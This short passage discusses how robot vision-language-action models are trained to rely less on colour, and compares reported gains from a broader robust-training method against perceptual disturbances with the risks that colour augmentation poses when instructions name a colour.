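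Some robot developers deliberately train their models to rely less on colour. *RoboBERT* (2025) trains with random changes of hue, saturation and brightness because its designers consider shapes, edges and textures more useful than colour. The two-ball trials show the risk of this when an instruction names a colour.

*On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo et al., 2026) reports that a more general robust training method beat the undefended π0 model by 30 points on a real robot arm under four types of disturbance, even with plenty of demonstrations. That work and the spotlight study use different robots, tasks and disturbances, so their figures can't show whether leaving hue unperturbed is better than a broader defence.
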